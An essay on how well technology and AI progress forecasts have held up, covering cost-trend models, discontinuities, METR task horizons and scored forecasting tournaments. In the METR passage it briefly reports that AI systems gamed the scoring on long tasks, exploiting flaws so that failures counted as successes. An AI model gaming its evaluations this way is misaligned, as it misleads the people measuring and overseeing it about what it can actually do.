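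Errors grow with the horizon for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has only an estimate of the average change. A small mistake in that estimate repeats every year. With *K* as the standard deviation of the yearly noise, *h* as the number of years ahead and *m* as the number of past yearly changes used, the variance of the error in log cost is:

*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

Take a product that costs $100 and has been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Suppose that *K* is 0.15 and that the forecaster has 33 yearly changes to work from, the values that Farmer and Lafond used for solar panels. The central forecast for ten years ahead is:

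100 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ $37

The standard deviation of the error is:

0.15 × √(10 + 100/33) ≈ 0.54

The outcome should fall within two standard deviations, between $12 ($37 ÷ e^1.08) and $109 ($37 × e^1.08), about 95% of the time.

Real errors were larger than this formula implies, because unusually good years tend to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a correlation between successive shocks. The table shows the results of both versions for the $100 product.

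| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks | Chance of costing over $100, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $67–123 | $67–123 | 26% |
| 10 | $37 | $12–109 | $9–158 | 8% |
| 20 | $14 | $2–74 | $1–136 | 4% |

Over longer horizons, the exact cost becomes harder to predict, but it becomes more likely that the cost will have fallen, because the trend's effect grows in proportion to time while independent shocks partly cancel out. Uncertainty about a trend therefore justifies a wider forecast range, but it is a poor reason to forecast no change.

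### Which way the cost forecasts erred

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous five yearly changes for each. A model with correlated shocks predicted the spread of errors well. Trend extrapolation slightly overpredicted progress at long horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the overprediction could be due to chance, and beyond that the evidence comes from fewer technologies.

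The choice of technologies probably made the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. A forecaster who saw the cost of one of these fall for five years could not have known that the improvement would not last. Most of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil shock raised the industry's costs.

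Recent forecasts of energy costs erred the other way, by expecting too little progress. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested experts' estimates and forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws against actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer. Simple rules have also matched human forecasters in tournaments. But every method in the study underestimated progress in almost every technology. These errors were not independent, since the same policies and market forces affected the whole energy sector. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers also notes that the study covers one period and a set of correlated technologies.

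Forecasts of solar power had some of the largest errors. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most energy-economy models had underestimated the spread of renewable energy and overestimated its cost. In an earlier working paper, Way and colleagues found that models had projected solar costs to fall by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, while actual costs fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would fall to 77% of their original level at the projected rate and 20% at the actual rate, so the average projection put the 2020 cost at almost four times its actual level.

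The International Energy Agency's main scenarios were wrong about adoption in a similar way. Successive editions showed yearly solar installations staying near their current level, a no-change forecast, while actual installations kept growing. The agency replies that its scenarios work out the consequences of existing policies and are not predictions. That describes the method fairly, but governments and companies used the scenarios as forecasts. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 review, still describes many projections for solar panels and batteries as too pessimistic.

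Trend extrapolation did better on solar costs but also underestimated how far they would fall. Farmer and Lafond's method, starting from 82 cents a watt in 2013, gives a central forecast of about 27 cents for 2024. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That is near the bottom of the method's 95% range of 6 cents to $1.28.

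Wind power also became cheaper than experts expected. In *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, Beiter, Wiser and colleagues found that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015. Forecasters who extrapolated the long-run trend would also have underestimated the fall in costs. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the recent learning rate for onshore wind was two to four times its historical level.

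Experts overestimated the cost of solar power but underestimated the cost of American nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that the nuclear forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Solar costs were falling fast and nuclear costs were rising, and in both cases experts expected less change than occurred. Extending the recent trend would probably have worked better for both.

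Experts may be more useful if they rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses these ratings to choose a reference class of past technologies with similar ratings, then applies their learning rates to the new technology. It reports that the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100% for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power.

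### How common are sudden jumps?

Some technologies have improved in sudden jumps, which a random walk with modest noise almost never produces. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years after the last record a new machine beats it by 200 units. That is 100 years of progress at the previous rate in only five years, so the jump is 95 years.

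AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, in 20 of the trends. Of those jumps, 39 were of at least a hundred years. Many came from trends too irregular to extrapolate confidently. Only 14 of the hundred-year jumps, in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), were clear departures from a well-defined trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes these 14 jumps to ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several measures. One of the events was the development of nuclear weapons, which produced roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive.

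The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing cases. AI Impacts (2019) describes the set as heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. The 32% is therefore best read as a loose upper limit for similar trends, although the researchers could have missed jumps in periods they did not study. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. It suggests that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would reduce the share to 8%.

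Turning these counts into a rate is harder. AI Impacts calculates an average of about 0.001 clear hundred-year jumps per trend per year. Over a decade, that gives a chance of:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^10 ≈ 1%

But AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If a measure gets four new data points a year, a decade brings 40 of them, and the chance becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^40 ≈ 43%

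Neither figure is a usable base rate for AI. The first is low partly because some trends cover centuries with hardly any data. The second assumes that each new data point is a separate opportunity for a jump, which is doubtful when several companies release similar AI models within weeks of each other.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them much rarer in fast trends. If a quantity doubles every 131 days, ten years of progress is about 28 doublings, so a ten-year jump would have to multiply it by about 250 million at once. A tenfold leap in one day would count as a jump of little more than a year. This may help explain why AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of its AI measures, which were the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the accuracy of image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that began the deep learning boom, won a competition in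 2012.

### Trends that bent or stopped

Trends can also change speed. After the printing press appeared, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Farmer and Lafond also found clear breaks in their cost data, though these were too few and too small to make forecasting useless. Nobody has counted, in a representative sample, how often long exponential trends slow down or end.

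Dennard scaling is a well-known computing trend that ended. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers reduced a transistor's voltage along with its size, a given area of chip would use about the same power even as it ran faster. The industry relied on this for about thirty years. The scaling broke down around 2005 because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and clock speeds stalled as a result.

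Chip makers had some warning in 2001, when Patrick Gelsinger of Intel said that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Intel kept working on a faster successor to the Pentium 4 until it cancelled the project in 2004. But equally serious warnings about transistor density proved wrong, so a known obstacle was not a reliable sign that a trend would end.

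AI Impacts found that the aircraft speed record rose by about 16 miles an hour each year until 1956 and by 129 a year after that. In 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane set a record of 2,193 miles an hour for jet aircraft, which still stands. If the faster trend had continued from that year, the record would now be about 8,600 miles an hour.

By 1976, growth in aircraft speeds showed signs of slowing. The new record was only 6% faster than the one from 1965, and airlines had largely rejected supersonic travel. Faster flight was still physically possible, since the experimental X-15 rocket plane had exceeded 4,500 miles an hour in 1967. But governments had little reason to pay for faster jets once missiles could do many of the same jobs. A forecaster could have learned more by asking who would buy the next aircraft than by studying the speed records of the 1950s.

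### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Trends that run into a limit often follow an S-curve. For the logistic curve, the formula is:

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)

The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with a logistic curve that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. When the logistic curve reaches 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate.

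| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

After seven years of doubling, the curves differ by only 11%, less than the error in many technology measurements. By year 10 the exponential forecast is twice as high as the S-curve, and by year 13 it is nine times as high. The ceiling is just as hard to estimate. With a ceiling of 10,000, the S-curve would be at 126 in year 7, so a measurement error of about 10% could change the estimated ceiling tenfold.

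METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its task-horizon data, and adds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. The lack of such evidence is a reason to reject a particular ceiling, but it can't rule out one several doublings away. The possibility of a ceiling also isn't evidence that one is near, since a ceiling was equally possible at every earlier point on the curve.

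### Trends in AI computing power

Growth in some measures of AI has already slowed without stopping. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over two years, the 2023 rate would have produced about a 36-fold increase, while 2.5-fold annual growth produces about a sixfold increase. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of that and suggests that a lull between chip generations could explain the data.

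The choice of period strongly affects the estimate. *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, by Emberson, reports that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes the surge of 2023, so it gives a faster trend than one starting in 2024. The errors in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts fell as they used more years of data, which supports using a long period. But doing so assumes that the underlying rate has not changed, and the surge makes that questionable here.

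The choice of measure also matters:

- The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.
- The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six, Epoch AI estimates.
- Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026.

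All of these are inputs to AI or ways of delivering it. A slowdown in chip sales would not by itself be a capability plateau, because better methods can get more from the same chips. It could still contribute to one later if progress depends on ever more computing power.

### The task horizon

METR's task horizon measures capability more directly. METR (2026) found that the horizon for a 50% success rate had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Each is a reasonable trend to extend, but over two years they imply very different increases:

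- At the rate since 2019, the horizon grows about 13-fold.
- At the rate since 2023, it grows about 48-fold.
- At the rate since 2024, it grows about 300-fold.

Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, forecasts from short series are much less certain. For a forecast five years ahead, *h* + *h*²/*m* is 5.8 with 33 years of data but 13.3 with three. With three years, most of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. Fast trends also tend to be noisier. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was on average about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement on a log scale. These figures come from cost data, so they are only a rough guide to the task horizon, but they suggest that forecasts of it should have very wide ranges.

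*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that allowed for the faster recent trend but was still too cautious. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Early in 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The author doesn't take that figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them.

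METR's time horizon estimates also depend on which tasks it includes. When it revised the task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. With this much uncertainty, an early bend of 10% or 20% in the trend would not be detectable.

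Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that by October 2026, METR's fit put the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. It also reports that reviewers of tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate because the systems had exploited flaws in the scoring. Counting those successes inflates the horizon, but it would exaggerate the trend only if such cheating had become more common.

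A larger problem is that the expanded task set is nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Without longer tasks, the measured horizon could level off while capability kept rising, and it might not show a sudden jump from 20 hours to 200.

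## Scored forecasts of AI progress since 2016

Enough AI forecasts can now be checked to compare several groups, including AI researchers, superforecasters, people worried about AI risk and the heads of AI companies. Most of their checkable forecasts are about capability, far fewer are about adoption, and hardly any are about economic effects.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They estimated when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do each of 32 tasks. Many of the dates fell within ten years, and the survey team expected these predictions to show how reliable individual experts were. The table gives approximate median dates for some of the tasks.

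| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Roughly on time: a program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late |
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time for major languages |
| Assemble any Lego set with ordinary robot hardware | 2025 | Late |
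| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | About five years early, judged by the 57 games researchers usually use |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Three or four years early, with ChatGPT |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | At least partly reached in 2026, though the definition also requires AI to think up the theorems |

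In this selection, AI completed the tasks that need only text, symbols or a screen by the forecast date or earlier, but it was late on the two that need hands. AI researchers would therefore seem too optimistic to someone who checked only the robotics forecasts and too pessimistic to someone who checked only the mathematics forecasts.

The respondents also forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave it an even chance by 2061. When the survey asked about the automation of every occupation, which should follow fairly closely, the equivalent date was about 2138. Forecasts by researchers from Asia and North America also differed by more than 40 years. These long-range dates depend so much on the wording and on who answers that small changes between surveys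 mean little.

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level AI hardly changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a survey in late 2019, put it at 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, but that change could be due to chance. AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and again got a date of about 2060. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gave 2047. The 50% date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

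ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Nobody knows yet whether 2047 is a more accurate forecast than 2060, but a shift of 13 years in a little over a year suggests that many researchers thought their field had underestimated progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months on their forecasts, whereas a survey respondent may spend a few seconds on each date. The organisers paid the 169 superforecasters and subject experts to argue with each other as well as to forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

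The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. Four of those concerned AI progress. Three were about scores on tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to what happened.

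| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underpredicted AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this counts against them depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the probability that the superforecasters' numbers gave to all four together would be:

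0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence of poor forecasting. But the same advance, larger language models with better training, lay behind all four. If one outcome made the others certain, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is the probability of the least likely outcome. For the experts, the corresponding range is about 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The true figure lies between these extremes, and the shared cause makes the four results closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. They are good evidence that the participants misjudged language models in 2022, but weak evidence that forecasters underpredict technology, or even AI, in general.

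Timing also affects which AI questions get scored. Forecasters on the Olympiad question predicted the year of the first gold medal, and if AI had failed in 2025, the answer would still be unknown. Such questions are resolved soonest when progress is fast, so the first results can make forecasters look more cautious than the full set eventually will.

The same forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

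Experts expected more change than superforecasters did, both in AI and in hydrogen and carbon capture. This made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about the other two. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters' caution about AI therefore seems to reflect a general habit of expecting less change, rather than a problem specific to AI.

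Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about slow-moving quantities. Neither explanation applies to AI benchmarks, where a no-change forecast would have been wrong every time. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and none that they beat trend extrapolation.

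A smaller exercise had already produced similar errors on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes benchmark forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. According to the review, AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, and results on MATH were far in the tail of what they had thought possible. In 2021 the forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was 50%. This exercise overlaps with the tournament in benchmarks and period, so it mostly confirms the same surprise about language models rather than adding a second one. Progress was slower than forecast on another test in Steinhardt's first round, which measured whether image-recognition systems withstand deliberate tampering.

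### People who expected fast progress

The next forecasts came from a very different group, 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. In late 2024 and early 2025, they forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

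OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The table therefore gives two starting scores where they differ.

| Benchmark | Starting score (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
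| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far more accurate than a forecast of no change would have been. On Cybench and OSWorld, where forecasters underestimated progress most, the median forecasts were 20 and 13 points too low, while the starting scores were 47 and 48 points too low. The exception is SWE-bench Verified, where anyone who had seen o3's 71.7% and assumed no further progress would have missed by 9 points, only slightly more than the median forecast's 7.

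The median FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. People who answered before o3 were around 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. The sudden jump in score with o3 moved many forecasters from too low to too high within weeks. Epoch AI's analyst, who argued in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%, thinks he read too much into that jump.

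Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, the share of ranges that contained it varied from 70% to 87% and averaged 81%, close to the ideal 80%. But all the ranges for a benchmark are scored against the same result, so this is a test on five outcomes, not hundreds.

Forecasts about risk varied in accuracy. At the time, OpenAI graded its models' dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity grade would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy grade would, and both did. The median was only 30% for a rise to high on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many respondents had doubted that AI could devise new threats, and overlooked how much it could help non-experts with known ones.

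The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained it.

An outdated baseline explains part of the underestimate. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the better figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Even respondents who thought machines might outperform humans at everything by 2030 underestimated how quickly revenue would grow.

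Respondents, however, overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Some of those with the highest forecasts assumed that job losses would alarm people during 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for it. The caveat is warranted because respondents who expected it after 2030 did just as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, so one year's scores could not show which group was right. The two groups can agree about next year's benchmark while disagreeing about how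 much will remain to be done once AI passes it.

The 2026 edition of the survey covers the whole year, so its forecasts have not yet resolved, but some individuals have scored themselves early. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made the 24-hour task-horizon forecast that soon looked too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she revisited her prediction that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

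The annual State of AI Report made 69 year-ahead predictions between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That hit rate is close to those in the older archives, though the report grades its own predictions, which cover business and politics as well as technology.

### LEAP's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, alongside members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* covers a survey from late 2025 that included a question about scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

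This makes the experts' forecast appear five years too late, but the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Solving two more than that was real progress, but a difference of two problems is an unreliable measure of how wrong the experts were. The forecasting question also allowed for new problem sets, on which scores could have been lower.

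In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest task horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. This is a stricter standard than the 50% success rate behind the most-quoted figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

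The public's median had therefore fallen within three weeks, and the experts' was only 18 minutes away. METR finds that the 80% and 50% horizons follow very similar trends. If the 80% horizon kept doubling about every 129 days, going from 3.1 to 3.4 hours would take:

129 × log₂(3.4 / 3.1) ≈ 17 days

The experts' median was therefore very probably too low, though the size of the error won't be known until the year ends. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

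Measurement error matters here because the forecasts and the result are so close. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Mythos Preview's horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. METR's published number will settle LEAP's question, but it is harder to say whether the panel was right about AI's actual ability.

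### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives a figure of 60% for 2040.

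On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and says Claude contributed a key idea near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day.

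An event that the panel gave about a one-in-five chance of happening by 2030 seems to have happened four years before that deadline. But LEAP's question has not resolved, because "solved" means accepted by the Clay Institute, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI made an original and important contribution that would probably have been impossible without it.

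The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will not award the prize on formal verification alone, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. If a journal publishes the work in 2027, the prize could come in 2029 at the earliest. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before, was awarded seven years after publication. With a similar delay, the correct answer for 2030 would be "no", even though AI had helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026.

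The 20% is therefore not the panel's probability for what happened in November. Some forecasters may have expected a proof by 2030 and an award later. Mayland, who read the rules closely, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He says he does not know how far the rules lowered other people's forecasts. The panel probably did underestimate progress, but we can't tell from this question by how much.

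Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), has the same difficulty. It requires that an AI "operating independently" solve the problem and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard either, because Alpöge steered the work.

LEAP also includes a clear test of adoption that resolves in 2027. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expects that share to triple every year, reaching 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland expects it to double every year, reaching 2.2%. He thinks capability grows quickly but is deployed slowly, because companies have to expand one city and one regulator at a time.

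### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known dated forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate first their own programming and then their research, and reach superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Readers in the forum discussion *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the actual figure was about 75%. At the end of the year the score was 80.9%, still below the August forecast.

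The scenario's accompanying graph also projected an 80% task horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025, and the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes suggests the forecast was roughly half a year too early. According to the scenario's self-assessment in early 2026, its measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder forecast for March 2027 would arrive about a year late.

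By the end of 2025 their model also put fully automated coding about three years later than before, and in early 2026 they reversed part of that change. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their mid-2026 revision, relies less on task horizons and more on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Since an uplift of 1 means no help, the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast today and the excess of 0.5 doubles every year, they will work 2 times as fast next year, 3 times the year after and 5 times the year after that. The forecasters prefer this measure because they are much less uncertain about what uplift would amount to full automation than about what task horizon would.

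The scenario's missed markers are weaker evidence against its writers' forecasting ability than against the scenario itself. At least one writer, Eli Lifland, had a median date for human-level AI of around 2031, well after the events in the story. Three of the project's staff also forecast well when they had to give numbers, coming 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench and scored poorly on those questions, but they did better than most on Cybench and public concern.

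In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's own work with AI to check forecasts of task length. He calculates that the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times too long at an 80% success rate, and that extrapolations of METR's horizon are 33 and 41 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

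METR warns, however, that its benchmark tasks are far cleaner than most paid work and that the human completion times it uses are those of a newcomer without background knowledge. A forecast of benchmark results can therefore be right even if AI's performance on real work lags far behind. Naam's figures are strong evidence against treating the task horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but much weaker evidence against the trend itself.

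Other observers also considered the possibility of very fast progress in 2025, which did not occur. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had found the arguments for it reasonably compelling. In one version, the 50% task horizon would have reached eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress fell short of that forecast even though he judged it to have been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

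The heads of AI companies have missed some dates more clearly. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Two years later, LEAP's experts still thought a weaker standard was likely to be decades away. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That did not happen across the software industry, though he later said it had happened at Anthropic. His claim was mostly about adoption, and a leading laboratory's use of AI is a poor guide to how much other companies use it.

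Mayland recalls Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A rival proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, almost two years after he spoke. Hassabis's estimate was closer than most of the panel's forecasts, though a reader in 2025 could easily have dismissed it as salesmanship.

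No one has systematically collected the laboratory leaders' predictions, so we cannot calculate a rate from these examples, just as we cannot from the old quotations about computers. The final table sorts the main results by what people were forecasting. Its entries overlap too much to count as separate trials, and the row for effects is nearly empty. The McKinsey entry covers respondents to the firm's survey, who expected more job cuts than occurred.

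| Target | Expected too little | Close | Expected too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tournament: language benchmarks, Olympiad gold. AI Digest: cybersecurity, computer use. LEAP: hard programming and, very probably, task horizon. Researchers in 2016: essays, competition mathematics | AI Digest: machine-learning research, hard mathematics. Researchers in 2016: poker, translation. Hassabis: Millennium Prize Problem | *AI 2027*: software benchmark, task horizon. AI Digest: software benchmark. Researchers in 2016: laundry, Lego. Musk: smarter than any human |
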